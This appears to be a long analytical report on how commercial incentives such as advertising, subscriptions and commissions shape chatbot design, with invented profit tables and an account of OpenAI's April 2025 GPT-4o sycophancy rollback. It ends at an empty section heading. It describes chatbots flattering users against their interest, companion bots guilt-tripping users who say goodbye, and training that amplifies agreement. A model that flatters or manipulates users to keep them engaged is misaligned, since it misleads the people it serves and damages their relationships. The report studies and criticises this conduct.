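# Steering AI toward human benefit: whether developers' incentives or public pressure can change product design

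## What would it mean to build AI for people's benefit rather than their attention?

A chatbot is a program that people talk to in ordinary language. ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google are general-purpose assistants. Replika and Character.AI are companion chatbots, which their makers sell as a friend, partner or character to talk to. According to *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. In June 2025, people on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent about 2.6 billion messages a day, and 73 per cent of those messages were unrelated to work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier.

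Under each product sits a language model, which produces text by predicting what comes next. The model's raw ability leaves a great deal open, and somebody at the company has to settle it:

- The default personality: how warm the chatbot is, how much it flatters, how readily it disagrees. Developers set this in training and in the standing instructions they attach to every conversation.
- Follow-up questions. An answer can simply stop, or it can close with an offer of more. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, observed that Claude and ChatGPT frequently end with a question or a suggested next step, and that ChatGPT had begun adding teasers for content the user would get by replying.
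- Memory of earlier conversations. According to the research that *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) reviews, references to past chats make a chatbot feel more personal and supportive, and targeted follow-up questions get people to disclose more. Longer conversations are not necessarily better ones.
- Notifications and other devices for calling people back. Replika rewards users who log in on consecutive days.
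- Age rules: who may use the product, how the company checks, and what a child gets that an adult does not.
- Advertising. OpenAI announced ads for ChatGPT in January 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called them a last resort. Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a last resort business model* (2026) gave the reported asking price as $60 per thousand views, triple Meta's average.
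- The decision to release a model, and the decision to withdraw one. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a model with a notably warm manner, some users who had grown attached to it were badly distressed.

A design change is a change in what the product does by default, or for whom, or in how the company trains the model, so a new mission statement does not count as one.

### Engagement, and three things "benefit" can mean

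Engagement is how much and how often people use a product. It is usually measured by daily users, session length, number of messages, and the share of users who come back the next day, week or month. Companies like these numbers partly because their server logs already contain them. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do. It says the company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which is still a measure of engagement, though a more defensible one than minutes spent.

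Heavy use alone doesn't prove harm, since people also return often to a good dictionary. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) makes a narrower complaint, against design that increases time, visits or interactions "against the person's will".

Benefit is harder to pin down, because people use the word for at least three different things.

One answer is to judge benefit by what users would endorse on reflection. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave, Askell and Carlsmith accept a user's reliance on the chatbot if the user would approve of it after thinking it over. For example, it is fine for someone to ask for code without wanting to learn to write it. Alex John London and Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University similarly argue that a beneficial system helps people live by their own considered goals and values.

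Another is measured well-being, where the judge is a questionnaire or some later outcome. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose following up with willing users days or weeks after a conversation, to ask about regret, clarity or progress toward a goal, alongside established instruments such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. They do not mean pleasant feelings in the moment. An athlete in training may be in real discomfort and still be better off for it. (Whether such measures are good enough to design by is a question of its own.)

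AI products also affect the user's family and friends and, at a larger scale, a society's shared stock of facts. Anderson and colleagues point out that nearly every measure a company optimises is about the individual user, so the company mostly doesn't see harm to anyone else.

Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister about money and asks a chatbot whether she was in the wrong. She mostly was, but the chatbot tells her that her reaction was understandable and that she was right to set a boundary. She feels better, thinks well of the chatbot and opens it again the next evening. Engagement is up, and a mood survey that night would also have shown a good result. A month later the sisters are still not speaking, and the woman may wish the chatbot had been franker. Her sister never got an apology, and no metric records the effect on her.

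The case is invented, but an experiment comes close to it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. They found that 11 leading models affirmed what users had done 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. They then asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel of their own, over eight rounds, with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that was willing to disagree. Those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The quarrels were low-stakes, and the experimenters recorded intentions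 just after the chat, so they did not measure whether people went on to repair fewer relationships. But the direction of the result matters more here than its size, because people were more inclined to return to the chatbot that did them more harm.

### From "time well spent" to chatbots

The complaint that technology is designed to capture people's attention predates chatbots. In 2013 Tristan Harris, then a design ethicist at Google, wrote a presentation called "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention" that went viral. He introduced the slogan "time well spent" the next year at a TEDx event in Brussels. The idea, which he developed with James Williams and Joe Edelman, was that technology should serve people's needs and values instead of maximising their hours on a device. Harris left Google at the end of 2015 and in 2018 founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit,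 with Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando. Mark Zuckerberg borrowed the slogan for Facebook that year. In 2020 the center's founders appeared in *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary that 38 million households watched in its first month.

The movement targeted particular features, which the Center for Humane Technology's *The CHT Perspective* still lists: red notification badges, infinite scroll, feeds ordered by algorithm, and rewards at unpredictable intervals. The movement argued that a business that depends on constant engagement will find the features that produce it, whatever its designers intend.

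In *Tristan Harris on How AI Worsens Ills Caused by Social Media*, Harris (2024) applied this explanation to AI. He called social media feeds, which picked what people saw, "curation AI", and chatbots and image generators "creation AI". Harris argued that anyone who looked at the incentives could have foreseen what social media would do, and could now do the same for generative AI. But the incentive he described for social media was engagement, which platforms sold to advertisers, while the one he described for generative AI was the pressure to be first to market. Rushing a product out is a different problem from tuning it to be hard to put down, and a remedy for one may do little about the other. The essay's remedy was legal liability heavy enough to cost the companies serious money.

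Two years later, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Roadmap* returned to the engagement argument. It alleges that AI companies profit from emotional dependence because dependent users keep chatting, and their chats yield data that improves the product. Its seven principles include a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm) and special protection for children against human-like design. Others deal with jobs, concentrated power and international limits on AI. The organisation presented the roadmap in April 2026, in the podcast episode *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future* (2026), as a programme for norms, laws and product design. It also runs what it calls psychosocial evaluations of AI products and drafts alternative designs, which it hopes product teams will build or legislators will require. Most of the programme aims to give designers'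 employers a reason to listen, whereas the 2013 presentation appealed to designers' own sense of responsibility.

### The argument in three premises

Put plainly, the case for steering AI toward benefit needs three things to be true:

1. Developers could give the same capability a different design.
2. Engagement and benefit come apart in cases that people can identify.
3. Someone has both a motive and the power to change the design.

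The easiest of these claims to support is that a different design is possible. Center for Humane Technology's *Humane Product Design* asserts it as a principle, but the quarrel experiment is better evidence because Cheng and colleagues had to build both chatbots. One endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. The other did not, but could still hold an eight-round conversation about someone's private life. Joshi and colleagues add that manipulative patterns differ from one platform to the next, which would be odd if the technology dictated them. They also caution that some of these patterns emerge from training unintentionally and that attempts to train them away sometimes fail, so developers may not get the design they choose.

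The premise about engagement and benefit requires only that we can identify cases where the two diverge; engagement isn't always bad. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models users who act in the moment against their own considered wishes. Some changes that raise engagement make these users happier and others make them less happy, and a platform that observes only engagement is poorly placed to tell which it has made. Anderson and colleagues accept ordinary preference ratings for summarising, coding and retrieval, but worry about advice and emotional support. Divergence is clearest when users have said what they want. Joshi and colleagues cite a study by De Freitas and co-workers in which companion chatbots answered 37 per cent of users' goodbyes by playing on guilt or the fear of missing out. Such tactics raised engagement after the goodbye by as much as 14 times. Slower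 harms are harder to detect. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with an AI predicts lower well-being through reduced human contact, and warns that a pattern of use can do harm even if no single exchange does. A predictive link is weaker evidence than an experiment, but this one concerns people whom an engagement chart would count as successes.

The shakiest premise is that developers have both the motive and the power to build AI for people's benefit. Motive is the greater difficulty because, as Anderson and colleagues note, usage-based pricing and retention targets reward more interaction even when the user would be better off with less. Power is less of a problem because developers control the defaults. The Center for Humane Technology complains that single individuals inside AI companies hold immense sway over product decisions, which may be bad for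 democracy but leaves campaigners with few people to persuade.

### Where people disagree

OpenAI's answer is that it already has a motive to benefit users. In 2025 it told them "Our goals are aligned with yours," arguing that people who get real help will keep subscribing and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The argument has some merit, because people do cancel subscriptions to things that don't help them, and no official has to define the good life for them to do it. But customers can only cancel over faults they notice, and Cheng's participants mistook sycophancy for quality. A company that judged its chatbots by return rates would have rated the sycophantic one as better. OpenAI had to withdraw an overly agreeable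 update in 2025.

Others conclude that the law has to give developers a motive to design for people's benefit. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, treats chatbots as products whose makers should be liable for injuries, just as a manufacturer is liable when its charger starts a fire. A *Supplementary Report* (2026) on chatbots for Virginia's legislature recommends that lawmakers regulate design features rather than content, and that they review a law's effects once it is in force. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) sees a moral panic and warns that nearly 100 state bills threaten to create a patchwork of rules. Many of these rules are copied from social media measures that Ambrose considers ineffective, such as age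 verification and blanket bans. Ambrose would still have policymakers promote transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, so the disagreement is about which rules to have and how many.

A more pessimistic view is that developers have little room to move, whatever they would prefer, because users of a franker chatbot may leave for a rival that flatters them. Cheng and colleagues similarly argue that developers have few incentives to curb sycophancy because it drives engagement. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary restraint, but an incomplete one for doing nothing. A rule that binds every competitor at once removes the disadvantage of going first, so anyone arguing for inaction also has to show that no such rule would work.

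The objection from paternalism would stand even if steering worked perfectly, because someone would still have to decide that the woman should apologise to her sister. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, favour AI that supports human flourishing, but warn that it can easily turn into hidden values and nudges toward a narrow idea of the good life. Askell and Carlsmith count lecturing and condescension among a chatbot's failures. Anderson and colleagues respond by proposing an opt-in mode in which users choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach, and can overrule it. They admit that defaults and labels would still steer people. This weakens the objection somewhat, because a chatbot must have some default manner, and one that developers derived from approval ratings steers people too. The objection keeps its full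 force against steering that is secret or that users cannot switch off, but has much less against a new default that users can easily see how to reverse.

### Routes of pressure, and what counts as a change

If the market does not give developers enough reason to build for people's benefit, outside pressure might. Outside pressure here means any penalty or reward that people outside the product team attach to a design choice. Users can leave or complain, and people who have been harmed can sue. Employees, boards, investors and app stores also have leverage. Legislatures and regulators can forbid or require a feature, and governments can also use taxes, subsidies and their own purchasing.

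Companies under pressure tend to produce announcements, so it matters how far a change has progressed. A company may have only announced the change, or it may have released it to users. Outside tests may have confirmed the change in the product's behaviour. Evidence that the change affects users, which is its purpose, is the hardest level to reach.

ChatGPT's break reminder shows how these levels differ. On 4 August 2025 OpenAI announced that, starting that day, people in long sessions would see a prompt suggesting a pause, so the change reached the first two levels. Joshi and colleagues later examined the pop-up's layout. "Keep chatting" was a large black button, while the option that ended the conversation was a line of faint text that read "This was helpful" and gave no hint of what it did. They classed the pop-up as a dark pattern, a design that manipulates users against their own interests.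 Beyond the layout, a test of behaviour would have to establish when the reminder appears and to whom. To learn whether the reminder benefits people, OpenAI would need an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to random groups of users. Some would see the reminder and others would not, and the company would compare when they stopped and how they were doing some weeks later.

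## When does a developer earn more by holding people's attention?

When someone takes a break that ChatGPT suggests, OpenAI can gain or lose money, depending on whether that person subscribes. A subscriber who stops for the night has already paid for the month, so OpenAI saves the cost of computing more answers. When a free user stops, OpenAI saves the same cost but shows fewer advertisements.

One formula covers both cases. For a single user in a single month:

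profit = F + a·n − c·n + R(n)·V

Here F is the fee, n is the number of messages, a is the average advertising revenue per message and c is the average computing cost per message. R(n) is the chance that someone who sends n messages will still be a customer next month, and V is the later profit the company expects from a customer who stays. One more message changes profit by a − c, plus V times the resulting change in R(n).

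Some invented figures show how extra messages can either raise or lower a developer's profit. Suppose a message costs 1 cent to compute, a subscriber who stays is worth $100 in later profit, and a free user who stays is worth $20. The free user sees an ad on every third answer, which earns 2 cents a message at $60 per thousand views, OpenAI's reported asking price in early 2026. Suppose also that another 100 messages raise the chance of staying by half a percentage point for people who already use the app habitually, and by 10 points for a subscriber who has hardly opened it.

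| Effect of 100 more messages (invented figures) | Heavy subscriber | Occasional subscriber | Free user who sees ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | $0 | $0 | +$2.00 |
| Computing cost | −$1.00 | −$1.00 | −$1.00 |
| Effect on renewal | +$0.50 | +$10.00 | +$0.10 |
| Change in profit | −$0.50 | +$9.00 | +$1.10 |

On these numbers, a break reminder saves the company money on a heavy subscriber and loses it money on a free user. The company also has a strong reason to draw occasional subscribers back. Under a flat subscription, it benefits when people use the product habitually, but longer use helps only if it builds that habit.

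### Purchases, metered use and commissions

In-app purchases are small payments for things inside a product, such as a new outfit for a companion character or a larger daily allowance of messages. An ordinary message earns the developer nothing, but it is another chance to sell something, and users who have grown attached to the character are more likely to buy. If the app sells the messages themselves, each one adds to profit directly. This is probably the worst arrangement for lonely people, because they spend more when they need more company.

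Business customers often connect their own software to a developer's model and pay per token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. The developer then profits from each extra message as long as the price exceeds the computing cost. Customers restrain the developer because they see the bill and want a smaller one. *The enduring paradox of the AI economy* (Ferreira, 2026) described how total costs can climb even as models become more efficient, because the number of tokens grows. An insurance company paying for a claims assistant will want short conversations, but a company that builds a companion app on someone else's model may want long ones because its income depends on its users' attachment, and the model's developer gets paid for every message.

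The developer of an agent, a program that carries out tasks such as booking and buying, can take a commission on each sale. An extra message then loses the developer money unless it leads to a purchase.

### Do computing costs remove the motive?

AI companies can answer the charge of chasing attention by pointing out that every response costs them money, while showing one more post in a social media feed costs almost nothing by comparison. Several companies rationed use in 2026. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Grok Bot, a personal agent that SpaceX launched in August, had reached 800,000 paid weekly users by November. But Elon Musk called its running cost "unsustainably high relative to revenue". He suggested that the company was cutting back the computing it allotted, so users hit their limits sooner, according to *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably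 high'* (Forlini, 2026). Instagram also caps AI use, and EMARKETER's *Meta turns AI into a paid business across Instagram and developer tools* reports that its head, Adam Mosseri, expects heavy users to have to subscribe eventually. OpenAI let its free users turn off ads if they accepted fewer free messages a day.

A company that limits how many messages people can send isn't trying to maximise messages. But these limits affect the heaviest users, and the most striking cases involve agents, which cost far more to run than a text reply. Each of OpenAI's agents, called Dots, has its own computer in the cloud. The limits are therefore weaker evidence about ordinary conversation, which is where people worry most about flattery and dependence.

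Subscription renewals are another reason to doubt that computing costs discourage developers from holding people's attention. A company can lose money on someone's conversations this month and still want that person back tomorrow. OpenAI's claim that its goals match its users' also rests on renewals. Managers may have growth targets that ignore computing costs, such as the target for daily users in OpenAI's 2025 "Code Orange".

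Investors who want growth push a developer to increase use, but those who want smaller losses push it to limit use, at least by people who don't pay. Investors value a young company on the profits they expect later, so a large and loyal audience can be worth having even while it loses money. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026) described pressure on OpenAI to justify a valuation of $852 billion before an expected public offering. By December, though, its computing bills were reportedly putting investors off. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, cited one report that the company expected to burn $45 billion that year and another that it was struggling to raise $20 billion.

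The most serious weakness in the defence is that computing costs fall. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for people paying $100 a month and by 2 December had opened them to people paying $20. The company told reporters that, on the harder everyday tasks, one of its newer models cost about a seventh as much as the model that first powered Dots. At that ratio, 100 messages in the invented table would cost 14 cents instead of a dollar, and the heavy subscriber, who was losing the company 50 cents, would earn it 36. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, plans to make its agent ten times more efficient within a year, according to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026). Agents may use up some of these savings by doing more work for each request, but falling costs could still remove the restraint without anyone deciding to remove it.

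### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published on 16 January before the company had shown any ads, promises that ads will not influence answers, that the company will label ads and keep them separate, and that it will not sell users' data or show advertisers their conversations. OpenAI also says that users can switch off personalisation and will always have some way to avoid ads, including a paid plan without them. It states, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI planned to test ads with adults in the United States on the free plan and the $8 Go plan. The ads would appear below answers, but not near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics.

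The argument for ads is that they widen access. Subscriptions exclude people who can't pay, and ads let OpenAI give those people more messages and better models. This is a real benefit, but it also suits OpenAI, which has a vast number of free users and a large computing bill. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion and its estimated computing costs at more than $9 billion.

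According to a commentary carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026), the pledge on time spent is the harder one to keep. It is also the hardest to check. Anyone can see whether an ad has a label, but an outsider would need OpenAI's internal targets and experiment results to learn what it optimises for. The pledge also doesn't cover how often people return. Ten short visits can carry as many ads as one long one, so the company could keep the pledge and still profit from making ChatGPT a habit.

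OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on 31 August that ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, less than 200 days after launch. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported that in October the company counted more than 100,000 advertisers and 83 countries. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported that Friar, the chief financial officer, put the annual rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. These rates multiply a short period up to a year, so holiday shopping probably inflates the latest one. In April OpenAI had expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, according to The Daily Upside, but the total should fall well short of that because the rate had only reached $1 billion by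 the end of August. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) noted that advertising agencies had been complaining publicly about poor results.

$3 billion is about $3 a year for each of a billion weekly users, while a subscriber on the $20 plan pays $240 a year. It is also roughly a third of a cent per message, at the mid-2025 rate of 2.6 billion messages a day. That average is crude, because it includes subscribers, who see no ads, and traffic has presumably grown since. But it is far below the 2 cents in the invented table, which describes a mature advertising business. For now, OpenAI probably has more to gain from turning free users into subscribers, or from selling more expensive ads, than from making conversations longer.

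How much a developer earns from attention also depends on how advertisers pay. By August, advertisers in most campaigns paid by the click or aimed for an outcome such as a purchase. A two-hour conversation about loneliness earns nothing on those terms, and OpenAI's rules should keep ads out of it anyway. A question about mattresses is worth much more. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) described a system that interprets what a user wants over several turns of conversation and then runs an auction. This gives OpenAI an incentive to encourage commercial conversations, and to extend them by a turn when that makes the user's intention clearer. A social media feed, by contrast, can put an ad beside almost anything. OpenAI still benefits from habitual use, because people take their shopping questions to the app they already use.

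As of late 2026, OpenAI had not withdrawn the January principles. In its August announcement, it said they still guide the company and repeated the promises about labels, answers, private conversations and user control, but it left out the sentence about time spent. That omission proves little, since the post is a sales announcement. However, OpenAI also promised new formats and "more native" ways for businesses to reach consumers, which will test the separation between ads and answers. It said its measures of trust and user experience had stayed strong but gave no figures.

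### Anthropic's case against advertising

In February 2026 Anthropic took the opposite position in *Claude is a space to think*, which says that Claude will carry no ads, no sponsored links and no product placements that users didn't ask for. It gives the example of a user who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant with no advertisers can look into stress, surroundings and habits, while one that depends on advertisers also considers whether there is something to sell.

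OpenAI's promise to keep answers independent of ads is meant to address this problem. Anthropic replies that even separate ads would give a company a reason to increase how long people stay and how often they return, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. It adds that advertising incentives tend to spread once revenue targets depend on them, and that developers don't fully understand how the goals they set shape a model's behaviour. Anthropic concedes that transparent or opt-in forms of advertising might avoid some of these problems.

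The reasoning about incentives is sound, and the formula gives the same result. But Anthropic gives up little by acting on it, because its revenue comes from business contracts and subscriptions, and having no ads helps it compete with a larger rival. Refusing ads sets a to zero, but Anthropic still has the same incentive to hold people's attention so that they renew their subscriptions. Claude, like ChatGPT, often ends its responses with a question or a suggested next step.

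Anthropic's website still carried the pledge in mid-October 2026. The company has kept the right to change its mind and promises only to explain why if it does. It will have reason to reconsider. Forlini reported in November that Anthropic was not yet profitable and had agreed to purchases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

### Why restraint can lose customers

Suppose two firms, A and B, each choose between a restrained chatbot and an engaging one that flatters users and coaxes them to stay. The profits below are again invented, with firm A's listed first in each pair.

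| | B restrained | B engaging |
|---|---|---|
| A restrained | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
| A engaging | 13, 5 | 8, 8 |

If B is restrained, A earns 13 by being engaging and 10 by holding back. If B is engaging, A earns 8 by matching it and 5 by holding back. So each developer earns more with the engaging design, whatever the other does. They end up with 8 each, although each would earn 10 if both held back. This result depends on the assumption that customers move toward the engaging product. Cheng and colleagues' quarrel experiment gives that assumption some support, since people were more inclined to return to the flattering chatbot.

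The result changes if enough customers will pay extra for a restrained product to raise a lone restrained firm's profit from 5 to 9. That firm would earn only 8 by copying its engaging rival, so it does better by holding back. But the rival earns 13 and has no reason to follow. One company can then make a good profit from restraint while most people keep using the other product. The split between Claude and ChatGPT over advertising looks something like this, and downloads of Claude rose after Anthropic ran advertisements about its policy.

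To change both companies' choices, someone has to make the engaging design less profitable. If a fine, a lawsuit or a tax on advertising took 4 from any firm that chose it in the original table, engaging design would earn 9 against a restrained rival and 4 against an engaging one. Restraint would earn more in both cases, at 10 and 5. With a penalty of only 2, engaging design would still earn more whatever the other firm did.

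Neely (2026), in *Meta free-agent economics*, expects price to make the problem worse. Neely argues that a free agent paid for by merchants will always undercut a subscription, and that companies such as OpenAI lack the advertising business to respond. The claim about OpenAI is already out of date, since it has 100,000 advertisers. The claim about subscriptions is too strong, because some people will pay to avoid a conflict of interest, but only if they know there is one.

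### Agents that shop

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026. It can browse, send email, book travel and buy things, and Meta (2026) says it keeps working after people close the app. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set it up within six weeks, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was more than $200.

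Muse is free for most people, with paid plans at $20 and $100 a month. Meta intends to charge businesses when Muse helps them complete a sale. According to Sunny K S in *Meta's Muse AI*, companies like Meta usually build an audience for years before charging anyone, but Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta would seek revenue "somewhat sooner" this time, partly because of computing costs. Meta already earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its apps, and Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more.

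In the formula, a commission on purchases replaces advertising revenue per message. At a hypothetical rate of 2 per cent, a $200 purchase would bring in $4, as much as 200 messages from the free user in the first table. The company does best when Muse finds a product quickly and the user approves it, so it has reason to keep conversations short. This is better for people's time, but it gives the company an interest in how they spend their money. It earns nothing if the agent advises someone to keep their old television or sends them to a shop outside the scheme. Usage figures would not reveal the harm, since a person who overspends through an agent may hardly open the app.

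In *Your agent, whose interests?*, Azhar (2026) doubts that an agent paid by merchants can be loyal to the traveller. Azhar usually books hotels through Hotels.com, whereas Meta has signed up Expedia. A commission doesn't prove that Meta's agent, Muse, favours merchants who pay, but a tester could check by giving it the same shopping tasks with and without a paying merchant among the options and comparing its choices. Amazon, which has blocked Muse, also has a conflict of interest, because it earned $68 billion from advertising in a year and agents don't look at ads.

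Meta says that Muse shares neither conversations nor the data on a user's virtual machine with its advertising systems. By contrast, Meta began using conversations with its older chatbot, Meta AI, to choose people's ads in December 2025 (Roytburg, 2025). The promise for Muse is a real restriction, but a company that takes a share of each sale has less need of targeted ads. Muse also makes unprompted suggestions. Meta gives the example of turning a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. Such a suggestion may be welcome, but it can also serve as both a notification and an advertisement. Users can adjust how forward the agent is, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. Anthropic has a stricter rule for commerce, which is that the user, rather than the advertiser, should start any dealing with a third party.

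OpenAI's Dots do much the same work but come with paid plans. Under the January principles, the plans for individuals, Plus and Pro, were to stay free of ads. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that finds a $300 price drop on a television its user bought and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. Under a flat subscription, OpenAI gains only a better chance of renewal from that refund, which suits the user well. But OpenAI pays for the computing each task uses, so it has a reason to do fewer tasks or give them to cheaper models, and the user may not notice a search that stopped too early.

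The arrangement may not last. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) quotes Altman telling reporters to expect a mass-market product for billions of people someday. Most of those people will not pay $20 a month, so OpenAI would need another source of revenue, most obviously merchants and advertisers.

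## How does an engagement target end up in a model's behaviour?

A company that wants people to use its chatbot more can write that goal into the chatbot's instructions. But most of a chatbot's behaviour comes from training. An engagement target can also enter when engineers decide what training rewards, or when managers decide which of the resulting models to release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers take a model that predicts text and train it on examples of good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt, each response gets a score, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, and someone has to decide how much each one counts. OpenAI's signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful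 and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. One source of evidence on what users like is ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

Engineers try many small changes to this recipe and combine the promising ones into candidate models. OpenAI tests the candidates in areas such as maths, coding and safety, and experienced staff talk to them in what the company calls a "vibe check". It then runs an A/B test on a small number of users, comparing thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model can therefore become harder to stop using even if no reward signal measures engagement, because managers keep choosing the version that people come back to.

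### How a small weight on approval picks the flatterer

In this hypothetical example, a developer scores two candidate models out of 100 for answer quality and for user approval, then releases the one with the higher weighted average.

| | Quality | Approval | Average with 10% weight on approval | Average with 20% weight on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank candidate | 80 | 60 | 78.0 | 76.0 |
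| Flattering candidate | 74 | 85 | 75.1 | 76.2 |

The flattering candidate gives worse answers, and it loses when users' opinions have a weight of 10 per cent. At 20 per cent it wins by a fraction of a point. Nobody in this example wanted flattery, but the developer's decision to count users' opinions a bit more was enough to select it.

Something similar happens inside training. People can't rate every response, so developers commonly train a second model, a reward model, to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what follows if those people lean slightly toward agreement. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

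Training can turn a preference that would be hard to notice in the ratings into a model's usual behaviour. Suppose that when a user states a false belief, raters prefer the response that agrees with the user 55 per cent of the time. Under the formula developers commonly use to turn choices into scores, agreement scores ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, higher than disagreement. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2β), where β is how hard training pushes the model toward high scores. A model that initially agreed 30 per cent of the time would agree 54 per cent of the time at β = 5 and 76 per cent at β = 10.

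This version gives every agreeing response the same bonus. When scores vary, a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can lead strong training to increase agreement, even if agreeing responses score worse on average. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. A model that agreed only 1 per cent of the time would still agree less than 3 per cent of the time at β = 5, because there would be so few agreeing responses to reinforce. That is a reason to expect more trouble with personal advice than with arithmetic, where a capable model's answers rarely vary.

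Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. This penalty leaves the rest of the model's behaviour as close as possible to what training would otherwise have produced. But a developer has to recognise when a user's belief is false, which is hard when the question is who was at fault in a quarrel.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

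OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, followed this path closely. The company had tracked how often people used the chatbot since early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement firm. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, recalled that this was controversial among colleagues who didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025 the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. This account comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

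Engineers had made many versions of an update and narrowed them to the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, one that staff called HH stood out. Four employees said that people in the test liked its responses better and were more likely to return every day. Then the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did its "vibe check". One member said the team found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and over the top in its praise.

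Accounts conflict on whether anyone had identified the problem as sycophancy, but they agree that people whose job was to judge the model's manner had doubts. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but that some worried more about tone and style and some thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company also had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its own rules discouraged the behaviour and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. The team therefore had no measurement to support its objection to a release that several measurements favoured.

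OpenAI said it released HH because the users who tried it had liked it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, when Altman announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users complained at once. One jokingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal and got the reply that the idea "has potential". By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. To limit the flattery quickly, it changed the instructions attached to every conversation late that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier model, which took about a day.

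In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Engineers had also made other changes, including to memory, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The table above shows this shift, though OpenAI did not publish the weights.

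OpenAI rolled back its worst update within days, but left hundreds of millions of people with a model that was still sycophantic, though less so. The restored model, called GG, dated from late March, and Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it had improved at maths, science and coding, and going back further would have lost those gains.

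Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, and some families have sued. Cases collected by journalists can't show how many of these crises would have happened without ChatGPT. The problem was not confined to HH, because Altman began receiving strange emails about revelatory conversations in March, a month before its release.

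OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. If that last rule had been in force in April, the Model Behavior team's doubts could have stopped HH from launching.

### GPT-5 and "Code Orange"

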